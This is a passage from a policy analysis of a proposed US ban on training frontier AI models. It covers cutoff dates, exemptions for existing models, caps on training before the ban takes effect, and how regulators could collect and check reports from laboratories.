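| Gray (US, pensions) | 5 months | Retroactive date in every bill | Upheld, then Congress cancelled it |
| German ship contracts | 8 months | Announcement, but with a later date | Upheld, one judge dissenting |
| Goed Wonen (EU, Dutch VAT) | 9 months | Press release naming the date | Allowed in principle |
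| Carlton (US, estate tax) | 14 months | None | Upheld |
| Eastern (US, miners' health care) | Nearly 30 years | None | Struck down |

An AI ban could easily reach back further than the first five. If Congress used the day of Sanders's announcement as the cutoff but had to wait until January 2029 for a new president, the gap would be more than 28 months. In the EU, the AI Act took over three years from proposal to publication. Courts might accept such a gap for a rule about future possession, which is less retroactive than a backdated tax, especially if there were clear warnings from the beginning.

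The practical problem with a past cutoff is bigger than the legal one. By January 2029 almost every advanced model in use would probably be less than 28 months old. A 2026 cutoff would force hospitals, companies and government departments to go back to models that most of them had stopped using, and Congress would come under heavy pressure to exempt the newer ones. Laboratories could foresee this, so they would doubt that the cutoff would be enforced and train anyway.

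The Senate faced the same trade-off in 1980, when it gave up the original pension date after more than a year of debate. Legislators who want a credible cutoff should probably tie it to the version of the bill that has a serious chance of passing, and publish the full text when they announce that version. The drawback is that laboratories get to keep whatever they trained while earlier versions were failing. Moving the date once, when a new Congress starts work, is less harmful than moving it repeatedly, because each move gives laboratories more reason to think the next date may not hold either.

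### Acting on rumours

Companies also learn from how governments set cutoff dates. If legislatures routinely backdate bans to the announcement, companies will act at the first rumour of a ban, because waiting for the announcement would be too late. The early cutoff will then make the rush happen sooner rather than prevent it.

There is some evidence that companies behave like this. Chinese firms stockpiled memory chips and some North Carolina forest owners cut their pines before anyone had set an official date. Rumours may even weaken a company's legal position. In a 1970s Court of Justice case about a sudden tax on potato exports, the customs authority argued that a trader who had "learnt by hearsay" of the tax could not claim to have been surprised by it. If courts accepted that argument for backdated laws, a legislature could in theory backdate a ban to when the rumour began. But a rumour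 has no text and usually no clear date, so it is hard to see how people could adapt their conduct to it.

The usual reply is that acting on rumours is expensive because most of them come to nothing. As a rough test using the earlier figures, suppose a rush costs $2 billion and earns $20 billion if a ban follows. If a rumour means a 3% chance of a ban, the expected return is $600 million, even if the exemption is completely secure. A laboratory that rushed after every such rumour would spend about $67 billion for each ban that arrived, and earn $20 billion from it.

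The model would also age while Congress debated. If smaller legal models nearly caught up during the delay and halved the scarcity rent, the ban would need to be at least 20% likely, instead of 10%, for the rush to be profitable. The laboratory also could not be sure it had acted early enough, since lawmakers might choose a cutoff date before the rumour.

The reply fails when an exempt model would be very valuable or rushing would be cheap. If a permanent, worldwide ban made an exempt model worth $100 billion, a 2% chance of having one would justify spending $2 billion. Post-training is the more likely problem. If improving an existing model cost an extra $200 million and added $8 billion to its value under a ban, rushing would be worth the money at any probability above 2.5%. A past cutoff may therefore stop laboratories from bringing forward their largest runs but not from doing extra post-training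 whenever a ban seems a little more likely.

An early cutoff would reduce the damage in one respect even if it only made the rush start sooner. If laboratories rushed in 2027 instead of 2028, the exempt models would be a year less advanced. But laboratories would keep what they learned from the early runs and could use it in legal training until the ban took effect.

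## What should count as a model trained before the cutoff?

In the invented calendar above, a laboratory began training its March model in January 2028 and finished in mid-March. With a cutoff of 1 March, the laboratory could keep the model if the exemption depended on when training began, but would have to delete it if the exemption depended on when training ended. A bill that exempted models "trained before 1 March" without specifying which date counts would leave the question to a court.

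The wording also affects what kind of rush follows, because laboratories will look for the cheapest way to qualify. One example is a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost roughly $300–600 million at the rental prices used earlier. A law could tie the exemption to any of four events.

| Event before the cutoff | Cheapest way to qualify | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed (5% of the total) | Pay a deposit on chip time | $15–30 million |
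| Run begun | Adjust the weights once | $100 |
| Run finished | Stop early and call the result finished | Whatever the run has cost so far |
| Model released | Give one customer access | The finished run, plus very little |

### Money committed or work begun

American tax law has used versions of the first two tests for wind and solar power. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a law ending tax credits for wind and solar projects that start operating after 2027. Projects are exempt from that deadline if they begin construction by 4 July 2026, so developers need to know what counts as beginning construction.

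For years, project developers could count as having begun construction either by doing significant physical work or by paying, or becoming liable to pay, at least 5% of the project's total cost. The developer of a $100 million solar farm could qualify by buying $5 million of panels and transformers and putting them in a warehouse.

Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "the artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". In August the IRS's *Notice 2025-42* (2025) removed the 5% test for all wind projects and for solar facilities larger than 1.5 megawatts, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *IRS Releases New Beginning of Construction Rules for Clean Energy Tax Credits* (2025) explains. To stop developers from splitting a large solar farm into small ones, the IRS adds together facilities that share an owner, a starting year and a grid connection.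 The change applied to projects not begun by 2 September, so developers had about two and a half weeks to buy equipment under the old test.

A spending test would be even weaker for AI. A laboratory can use chip time to train any model or serve any customer, so it could assign a payment to whichever model it later decided to build. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent chips, which would cover a 5% deposit on at least 500 runs of the size in the table.

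The remaining test for wind and solar requires physical work "of a significant nature". Digging a turbine foundation and installing the racks that hold solar panels both count. Factory work counts if the developer ordered the parts under a binding contract, but not if the manufacturer normally keeps them in stock. Planning, raising money, obtaining permits and clearing the site don't count.

The developer must then work continuously until the project is finished. The IRS excuses interruptions outside the developer's control, including bad weather, late permits and equipment shortages. It also treats the work as continuous if the project is running by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year work began. A developer who dug one foundation in June 2026 could therefore stop work for years and still qualify if the project is running by the end of 2030.

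The new rule is therefore less strict than it sounds. The IRS wrote that it would ensure developers had built a "substantial portion" of each exempt project by the deadline, but the test has no minimum amount of work. Removing the 5% option may even have made qualifying cheaper for a developer with a site ready for digging.

Starting a training run is easier still. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the training software processes 10 million word fragments before each adjustment to them. By the earlier rule of thumb, one adjustment takes 6 × 10^19 operations, which 100,000 H100s would complete in under two seconds. A laboratory could start fifty runs the day before the cutoff, each with a different design, and decide later which ones to continue.

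Requiring continuous training would help, because no laboratory has enough chips to keep fifty large runs going at once. But the law would still have to give unfinished runs time to finish. If it allowed nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly the longest useful run, a million H100s could perform nearly 10^28 operations after the cutoff, about 19 times as many as were used to train Grok 4. A continuity rule would also punish a laboratory for stopping to investigate a fault. The IRS excuses delays that a government requests in writing for public safety, and an AI law would need a similar exception.

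Selling unfinished work causes another problem. The IRS lets a buyer who takes over a partly built project keep its starting date, but not a buyer who acquires only the equipment. Without such a restriction, a laboratory could start extra runs and sell copies of the weights to companies that had missed the deadline. A law could avoid all of these difficulties by exempting no unfinished work, as the data center bill before the U.S. Senate does.

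### Finished or released

If a model had to be finished before the cutoff to count, a laboratory would need to do most of the training by then. But nothing marks the end of a training run, and every saved copy of the weights is a working model, so a laboratory two-thirds of the way through a run on the cutoff date could declare its latest copy finished.

The early copy would be somewhat, but noticeably, worse than the intended model because it would miss the end of the run, when engineers usually make progressively smaller adjustments. If the laboratory had to keep the model as it was, the law would lose little of its effect. But if further training were legal, the laboratory could resume immediately and call it post-training. The strictness of a rule that training must finish before the cutoff therefore depends on the limits on what can be done to the model afterwards.

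Release is easier to prove because customers notice it, but it doesn't take much to release a model. The EU's AI Act dates its exemption by release, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as released when a company first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Copying it onto one customer's computers is enough. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a service to others.

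A release test, which would exempt only released models, would encourage the wrong behaviour. Laboratories keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with at least three in 2026. Under this test, a laboratory would have to put such a model on sale or lose it, even if it had doubts about the model's safety. Publishing the weights online would also count as release, and no later law could recall the copies. The finishing test seems the best of the four, provided that the law also limits later training.

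### When an exempt model changes

In the same guidelines, the European Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same life cycle and does not create a new model. The AI Act's extra time for older models covers their entire life cycle, so a developer could keep improving an older model without losing the extra time.

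A broad definition suits the Act's ordinary duties. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks throughout the life cycle, so a longer life cycle means a longer duty. Under a training ban, the same definition would instead extend the exemption through every upgrade.

If another company modifies a model using more than a third of the computation that went into the original, the Commission will generally regard that company as the provider of a new model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the most powerful class. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that a company that significantly changes an exempt model after the cutoff should have to follow the Act's rules for the changed version.

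The Commission's April 2025 draft applied the one-third test to the original developer as well, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final version applies it only to others, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. But a ban that copied the final version would let each leading laboratory train its exempt models without limit.

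Even the draft version would be too generous for a ban. If an exempt base model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit would be a third of that, or 10^26, and a laboratory could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training without reaching it. That addition alone would be nine times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and more than four times Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

Much smaller amounts of additional training have changed models greatly. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its R1 model by applying reinforcement learning and other post-training to the base version of an earlier model, V3. R1 scored 80% on a difficult American mathematics contest for high school students, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek reported that this training used about 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000. At 5–20% utilization, that is between 3 × 10^22 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP, or no more than about 3%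 of the compute used to train V3. The Commission justified the one-third figure by saying it expected a change of that size to be significant, but R1 suggests that a change a tenth as large can be significant too.

### Counting the later training

Any limit on added training also needs rules for measuring it. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A laboratory that reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training might have used 1.17 × 10^26, which is over the limit in the example. If it had also overstated the base run by the allowed margin, the added training would be 56% of the compute actually used in the base run. This tolerance is reasonable for deciding who must file documents, but a law with prison terms would need detailed records from the chips.

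A laboratory could also divide its post-training into several updates. If the law compared each update with the model as it stood just before, the laboratory could add 30% each time, and nine updates would multiply the total computation more than tenfold. The law can prevent this by comparing all training since the cutoff with the computation used before it.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which operations to count, because much of the computation only generates attempts at tasks. The Commission's approach to synthetic training data is a sensible one to use here. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count tests of the finished model or failed experiments whose results it discarded.

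The guidelines leave a larger gap for distillation, because the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the model that provided the answers. Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, a laboratory could legally use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the answers of its exempt one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for strict limits on AI, would count the compute used to train both models, which would put the new one far above the threshold.

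Aguirre's rule is better for a ban, but it can't cover every case. The internet already contains a lot of text that AI models wrote, and any new model will learn from some of it. The Commission excludes publicly available artificial data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other text. A ban could limit the stricter rule to developers who deliberately collect another model's answers, although intent is harder to prove than a total.

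### Freezing the weights

The law could avoid most of this counting by exempting only the exact weights that existed on the cutoff date. It could identify them by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. On the cutoff date, each laboratory would send the government a fingerprint of every model it wanted to keep. An inspector could later recalculate the code from the laboratory's copy and compare the two. A trillion-weight model fills about two terabytes, so the calculation would take a few hours at most.

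Registering fingerprints of saved models by the cutoff would settle most arguments about what existed when. A laboratory could still register hundreds of saved copies from unfinished runs, but it could only use them as they were. The method works less well with a cutoff in the past, because nobody would have registered anything on that date and investigators would have to rely on training records and chip bills, which a laboratory could alter. A government that wanted the announcement date as its cutoff could ask for fingerprints within a few days of the announcement, which would leave little time for more training.

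Fingerprints are so exact that they would also flag harmless changes. Laboratories often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run, and this changes the fingerprint. They would need to register the rounded versions too, or agree on a conversion method that inspectors could repeat.

Laboratories could also improve the model without changing the registered file. They could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, stored in a separate file, that changes how the main model behaves. The law would have to treat any newly trained weights that run together with an exempt model as a change to it. Better software can also help, for example by letting the model search the internet or make several attempts at a problem. A fingerprint can't prevent that, so even a frozen model would become somewhat more capable.

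### Security fixes and safety updates

The main drawback of freezing a model is that its developer can't retrain it when someone discovers a fault. People regularly find new jailbreaks, and some faults show up only after months of use. In June 2026 Anthropic needed less than three weeks to improve Fable's safeguards and bring the model back. Under a freeze, a developer would have to fix such a fault without changing the weights or switch the model off.

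A laboratory could still make many repairs, such as blocking suspicious users, changing the model's written instructions, or training a small separate model to screen questions and answers. These measures don't help if the weights are public, since anyone running their own copy can remove the filters. They also leave the underlying ability in place. According to Sanders and Casar, the bill's new federal agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which would usually require further training. A complete freeze would therefore conflict with one of the agency's tasks.

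A small allowance for further training is the obvious compromise, but few proposals include one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only one sets a fixed limit on post-training. That draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would let people keep using existing models but prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

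No single FLOP limit will permit every useful repair and prevent every large gain in ability. For a model that uses a trillion weights for every word fragment, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion fragments, or the text of more than 100,000 novels. That should easily cover most safety updates, but it is also about as much as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each fragment, so a model like it can train on far more text with the same allowance.

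A regulator could instead approve repairs one at a time. The laboratory would submit the changed model, the regulator would compare it with the old version on a set of difficult tasks, and an approved version would get its own fingerprint. Laboratories would have an incentive to present upgrades as repairs, and some changes really are both. Users would also be stuck with the faulty version until the repair was approved. In urgent cases, the law could let the laboratory install a small repair immediately, on condition that it withdraw the repair if the regulator later objected. Adding a low limit on total training would reduce the damage if the regulator made a mistake.

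### Letting the exemption expire

An exemption with an end date reduces the reward for rushing. Suppose the $20 billion scarcity rent from the earlier example arrives evenly over five years, or $4 billion a year. If the ban has a 30% chance of taking effect, spending $2 billion on a rush pays only if the exemption is worth more than about $6.7 billion, so it must last longer than 20 months. But a laboratory that can wait until the president has signed the ban is nearly certain to collect, so it would rush for any exemption longer than six months.

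Few legislators would want to take models away from existing users after six months, but they could vary the period depending on when a model was finished. Models that existed before the announcement might stay legal for five years, while any finished later would get six months. This is gentler than denying the later models an exemption, and it would give hospitals and companies some time to replace them.

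Laboratories may doubt that a legislature will enforce the end date, since the EU postponed its high-risk rules at a late stage. Customers who depended on an expiring model would ask for more time, and its owner would support the request. An expiry date several years away would therefore deter a rush less than the arithmetic implies.

Expiry also makes limits on retraining less dangerous, because attackers find more weaknesses in a frozen model the longer it stays in use. A laboratory that can't fix those weaknesses by changing the weights should probably not still be running the model ten years later.

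## How can a law limit and monitor training during the notice period?

Rules about which models a laboratory may keep reduce the reward for extra training, but the training stays legal until the ban takes effect. If a legislature doubts that these rules will survive, since the backdated pension charge did not, it can also limit how much laboratories train before then. American regulators have had a similar power over consumer goods since 1972.

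### Caps on stockpiling

The Consumer Product Safety Commission writes federal safety standards for household products. It normally gives manufacturers between 30 and 180 days before a standard takes effect. A standard applies only to goods made after that date, so manufacturers have a reason to stockpile products first. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* lets the Commission prohibit stockpiling, defined as making or importing a product, between the day the Commission issues a rule and the day the rule takes effect, at a "significantly greater" rate than in an earlier base period. For each rule, the Commission chooses the base period and decides how large an increase counts as significant.

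The Consumer Product Safety Commission used this power for dressers, which can tip over and crush children who climb them. Its *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022) came out on 25 November 2022 and required new dressers and wardrobes to pass a stability test from 24 May 2023. Until then, the number of units a manufacturer made or imported in any month that would fail the test could not exceed 105% of its output in the median month of the previous 13. Using the median meant that one unusually busy month would not raise the limit. Americans bought about 20.6 million of these units in 2021, so an extra 5% for six months would still have allowed roughly half a million additional unstable ones.

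The dresser cap ended after Congress passed its own law on dresser safety in December 2022. The replacement standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023), has no section on stockpiling. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Commission's caps reduce stockpiling of any product.

Some of its other caps were looser. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited stockpiling* let makers of custom window coverings produce up to 120% of their base rate and choose any 180 days in the previous five years as the base. (An appeals court struck down the whole window covering standard in 2023.) Although makers of adult bed rails had only one month before their standard took effect, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited stockpiling* (2023) still limited them to 105%.

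### Engines and cars

EPA's rules for engines restrict stockpiling without setting a percentage. An engine usually belongs to the model year in which the factory installs its crankshaft, so a manufacturer could otherwise install thousands of crankshafts in December and finish the engines under the old standard months later. *What general actions does this regulation prohibit?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids manufacturers to depart from their normal production and inventory practices to build up stocks before a new standard takes effect. EPA can demand eight years of records to establish what was normal. Manufacturers must also finish smaller engines within 30 days of the end of the model year, and larger ones within 60. Another part of the Code bars equipment makers from knowingly installing engines that a supplier stockpiled illegally.

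Disputes over half-finished engines can take years to settle. In 2021 the truck maker Navistar agreed to pay $52 million over 7,749 engines that it had treated as 2009 models but finished building in 2010.

EPA's approach would be hard to apply to AI. Laboratories have no stable "normal", because their computing power has grown severalfold each year, and xAI did not exist until 2023. Even the 30 days for finishing would be far too long, because a million H100s could train two models the size of Grok 4 in that time. The rule about buyers is more useful. An AI law could bar cloud companies and customers from running a model they know a laboratory trained in breach of a cap.

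When a new technical requirement for vehicles takes effect, the European Union limits what manufacturers can do with unsold vehicles that meet only the old one. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), each member state can let a limited number of these "end-of-series" vehicles onto the road. For cars, the limit is 10% of the number of vehicles of the types concerned that entered service there in the previous year, or 100 vehicles if that is more. The allowance lasts 12 months for complete vehicles, according to *Making available on the market, registration or entry into service* (2020). The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, accepts the arrangement in its *Position Paper on End of Series* because of the economic and environmental benefits.

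A manufacturer that built three years' worth of old cars could therefore sell only a few of them. Similarly, a training ban could let each laboratory keep two exempt models, however many it had trained by the cutoff, so a third model would be worth little. But the laboratory would keep its two best models, so it would still have a reason to use all its chips to train a single very good model.

### A cap on training computation

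A cap like the one on dressers could limit the computation itself. Suppose a laboratory used 10^26 FLOP a month on training in the base period, and the law caps it at 110% of that rate for the six months between enactment and the effective date. The laboratory could use

1.1 × 10^26 × 6 = 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The cap would prevent about three quarters of the 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI could have used in the earlier estimate of a six-month rush. But OpenAI could still train one model with as much computation as Grok 4 and eight more with as much as GPT-4. In normal times it might have divided the same computation among many smaller models. A limit on the total works well for dressers because each one is about as dangerous as the next, but it does little to stop a laboratory from concentrating its computation on one exceptionally large model.

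The law's counting period also matters. The dresser rule limited output in every month, whereas the window covering rule counted it over 180 days. A laboratory with a single six-month allowance would do best to save it until the end. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch estimates, each operation would achieve nearly 60% more after a five-month wait. The laboratory could then use all 6.6 × 10^26 operations in the last 30 days, with about 640,000 H100s. A monthly limit would prevent this, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take at least four and a half months.

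Lawmakers would also have to decide which computation to count. If the cap covered everything a laboratory uses for research and development, the laboratory could cancel experiments and use that computation for final training runs. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research computing on final runs, so it could have done up to ten times as much final training under such a cap. If the cap covered only final runs, laboratories would call their large runs experiments. It would be better to count every run above a certain size, whatever the laboratory calls it.

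The law could also limit the training for each model, so that one large run cannot use up the allowance. This limit would need to count all the training that goes into a model, including runs that continue from the same weights, just as the IRS adds together the parts of a divided solar farm.

| Rule during a six-month notice period | Largest new model (FLOP) | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.7 × 10^27 | Everything |
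| 110% of the base rate | 6.6 × 10^26 | The laboratory can put it all into one model |
| The same, with no model above 10^26 | 10^26 | Six new models, trained with better methods |
| No training of models at or above 10^25 | Just under 10^25 | Laboratories may rush before the rule starts |

None of the numerical caps would restrain post-training much. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with at most 10^23 FLOP, so an allowance of 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cover thousands of such upgrades. If lawmakers worry about better versions of existing models, they need to restrict changes to those models as well as the size of new ones.

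### A full standstill

The last row of the table describes a standstill, a duty not to start or expand an activity while the government makes a permanent rule. The Sanders–Casar pause is a strict version. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, laboratories could not train, modify or fine-tune any system at or above the threshold until the new department had its staff and rules. They also could not deploy unreleased systems, so a laboratory that hurried to finish a model before enactment could not sell it during the pause.

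A standstill is simpler to enforce than a cap because inspectors need to find only one forbidden run, not add up hundreds of legal ones. But a standstill that begins at enactment doesn't restrict training during the debate beforehand, which lasts seven months in the invented calendar. Congress could shorten this unrestricted period by passing a temporary standstill law first and debating the permanent ban afterwards. A two-page bill that expires after a year should be easier to pass than one that creates a federal department, though the same opponents would fight it and the president could still veto it.

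Towns use standstills for this purpose when they rewrite their zoning rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two freezes that stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while planners studied the damage to the lake. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation. The Court disagreed, partly because without a freeze, landowners who expect a strict plan would hurry to build before it takes effect. It also warned that courts should be especially sceptical of freezes longer than a year.

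A laboratory would have a weaker claim than those landowners because it could keep using its chips to serve customers and train smaller models, while they could build nothing at all. But the Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, and a president who disliked the law could leave the department half staffed for years. If the standstill expired unless Congress voted to extend it, it would be easier to defend in court but less effective as a ban, because it could lapse.

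### Choosing the base period

A cap needs a base period that ends before the cap is announced. If the law copied the dresser rule, it would use the median of the 13 months before enactment. In the invented calendar, those months run from September 2027 to September 2028, and the last seven come after the announcement. A laboratory that doubled its training in those seven months would double the median, because seven is a majority of 13. Its allowance for the next six months would rise from 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^27. The laboratory would already have used an extra 7 × 10^26 FLOP to raise its allowance, so the cap would have caused part of the rush it was meant to prevent.

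Dresser manufacturers had the same opportunity. The Commission proposed its standard on 3 February 2022, so nine of the 13 months in the base period came after the proposal. The Commission had been more careful with matchbooks. The section on prohibited stockpiling in the Code of Federal Regulations let matchbook manufacturers choose any 365 days as their base, provided those days ended by 31 December 1975. The Commission issued the matchbook standard in 1977.

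For a revived version of the Sanders–Casar bill, a safe base period would end in August 2026, just before the sponsors announced the original. But such an early base period would make a cap very restrictive in an industry that grows this fast. If a laboratory's training grows fourfold a year, even the dresser formula would hold it to less than half of what it was doing when the cap began. At that growth rate, a 110% cap with a base period in August 2026 would allow about 4% of normal training if the bill were enacted in January 2029. Laboratories could reasonably argue that the law had nearly halted training unintentionally.

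Capping the share of chips used for final training runs would avoid this problem. On the earlier estimates, OpenAI used about 5% of its chips for these runs at the end of 2025. A law could hold each laboratory to its own past share, so its allowance would grow as it added chips. This would block the easiest way to rush, moving chips from other work, but permit ordinary growth. That would be acceptable if lawmakers want to prevent only the rush, but not if they also want to prevent the progress that laboratories would make without one.

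### What laboratories should report

The government can't enforce any of these limits without knowing what laboratories are doing. Each laboratory would need to report four things as soon as possible after the announcement:

- training runs under way, with their start dates, locations and FLOP so far
- runs planned for the notice period
- chips it owns, rents or has ordered, and where they are
- fingerprints of the model weights it already has.

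The list of chips would help inspectors check the reported training. For example, a laboratory with 500,000 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^26 operations a month at 40% utilization. If it reported using 5 × 10^25 operations for training and claimed that customers used the rest, an inspector could ask for records of the customers' requests.

Several governments have already required some of this information.

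| Rule | Models covered | When reports are due | Training in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, revoked) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Regularly, once the government asked | Yes, and planned training |
| AI Act, Article 52 (EU) | Above 10^25 | Within two weeks | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | At release; most serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
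| S. 2938 (US bill) | Above 10^26 | On request | Possibly |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to a full inventory. It gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies to report their current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at their peak, had to report its location and size. In January 2024 the White House said that the department had begun to demand the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry. The department later proposed permanent quarterly reports but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

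Ninety days would be too slow before a ban. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI could have used about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP on final training in that time, enough for nearly three models the size of Grok 4. In two weeks it could have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of what one such model needs.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to make an estimate before the main training run begins and to notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. This is the best existing precedent for reporting runs, but it doesn't cover a developer's stock of chips. It is also unclear whether developers would have to report a model they never intended to offer in Europe.

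The state laws focus on safety after training. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries might reveal an unreleased model, but not how many more are in development.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. It would require a developer to give the Secretary of Energy information on request, including code, training data, weights and details of the training, and would bar the developer from releasing its model if it did not comply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, broadly supports the bill, but its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI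 Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

The bill reaches a little further than that criticism implies. Its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could arguably ask about a run in progress. But the bill defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the laboratory could reply that its unfinished model did not count yet. The Secretary would also be unlikely to ask about a run that nobody had disclosed, so a law for the notice period would need to require developers to report their runs without being asked.

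### Who would receive the reports

The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would not yet exist when laboratories had to file their first reports. The Department of Commerce is the obvious substitute because it has collected such reports before and already licenses chip exports. The Department of Energy has more experience of protecting secrets, since it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but S. 2938 would give it 90 days to set up its programme. A ban could require laboratories to report to Commerce at first, then transfer the records to the new department later.

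Officials could also ask for training plans through the voluntary review that the White House set up in June 2026, but companies with something to hide would be the least likely to share them.

The ban can't require anyone to report before it is enacted. A president who supported the ban could order another industry survey under the Defense Production Act, if Congress had kept the Act in force. If the president opposed the ban, a congressional committee could still subpoena the records. Democrats control both chambers from January 2027, so their committee chairs could do this without the president's consent. A determined company could delay compliance in court for months, possibly for longer than the notice period.

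Fingerprints are easier because a laboratory could publish them without anyone having to receive them. Sponsors could announce that the ban would exempt only models whose fingerprints were published within seven days. Every laboratory that wanted an exemption would then have a reason to publish before any law required it.

### Checking the reports

Many laboratories rent their chips, so the companies that own the data centers can confirm part of what the laboratories report. A cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips each customer rented, where and for how long. It usually can't see what the customer's software is doing, but it may be able to make a good guess about whether the chips are training a model. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock and exchanging data with one another, whereas the load from serving users rises and falls during the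 day. However, a laboratory could make training look less regular, and generating attempts for reinforcement learning already looks much like serving users.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. A similar rule for the notice period would have to cover domestic customers too. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, would then be reporting on a competitor. When Google trains its own models, no outside provider could confirm what it reports.

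Inspectors can use electricity records to check how many chips a laboratory runs at sites it owns. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 150 megawatts, including cooling. If a company reported 50,000 chips at a site that drew 150 megawatts for three months, inspectors would have reason to suspect undeclared chips. Some sites generate power with their own gas turbines, so inspectors would need fuel records as well. They couldn't reliably tell from electricity use whether declared chips were training a model or running one.

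*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the training itself. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the laboratory would keep copies of those weights and a record of the training data. An inspector could then pick two copies, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result matched the later copy. Repeating a small random sample of the training would make it risky for the laboratory to give a false account. But the method needs chips that keep trustworthy records, and inspectors have to find the chips before they can check them. The method is unlikely to be ready for a ban within the next year or two.

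### False reports and work moved abroad

A company can exaggerate how much training it did in the base period, even if that period has already ended. This is easy when training is measured in FLOP, because the figure depends on utilization. A company that claimed 40% utilization when the true figure was 20% would double its allowance. The law could count chip-hours instead, since bills and delivery records show how many chips a company had. The company could still claim that chips used for experiments or customers had been training large models, and old records may not show how the chips were used.

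Under a 110% limit, a new laboratory that did no training in the base period would have no allowance. The law could give every company a small minimum, like the EU's 100 vehicles, but companies might then create subsidiaries to collect several minimums. Counting all companies under common control as one would prevent the simplest version of this.

Fines are a weak deterrent to late or false reports. EPA's engine rules allow up to $44,539 for each day of violation, at 2016 rates, which comes to about $8 million over six months. S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million over the same period. Neither amount would deter a laboratory that expected an exempt model to earn it $20 billion in scarcity rent. Denying the exemption to any model that the laboratory failed to report on time would be more effective, because the laboratory would then need to be honest about the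 models it most wanted to keep.

Losing the exemption would not deter a company that never intended to reveal its model. The threat of prison might, because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Knowingly giving false information to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Rewarding employees who report hidden runs would also make a large run harder to hide, because it involves many engineers. No similar measure would expose a small team doing a few days of post-training.

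Laboratories could also train abroad without shipping any chips, by renting a foreign data center and sending the weights over the internet. A two-terabyte model takes less than half an hour to transfer on a fast connection. The law should therefore count all training by an American company and its subsidiaries, wherever it takes place, and require the first report to include foreign sites. In a press release in the Orlando Advocate, the bill's sponsors promise penalties for anyone who attempts to "circumvent the pauses", which could cover training abroad if the bill's text applied there.

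American inspectors can't simply enter a foreign data center, however, and a foreign owner may refuse to hand over its records. The United States could threaten to withhold future chips from countries that refused to help. That threat would work better on a country still building its data centers than on one that already had its chips. It would not stop foreign laboratories from training their own models.

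### Protecting the inventory

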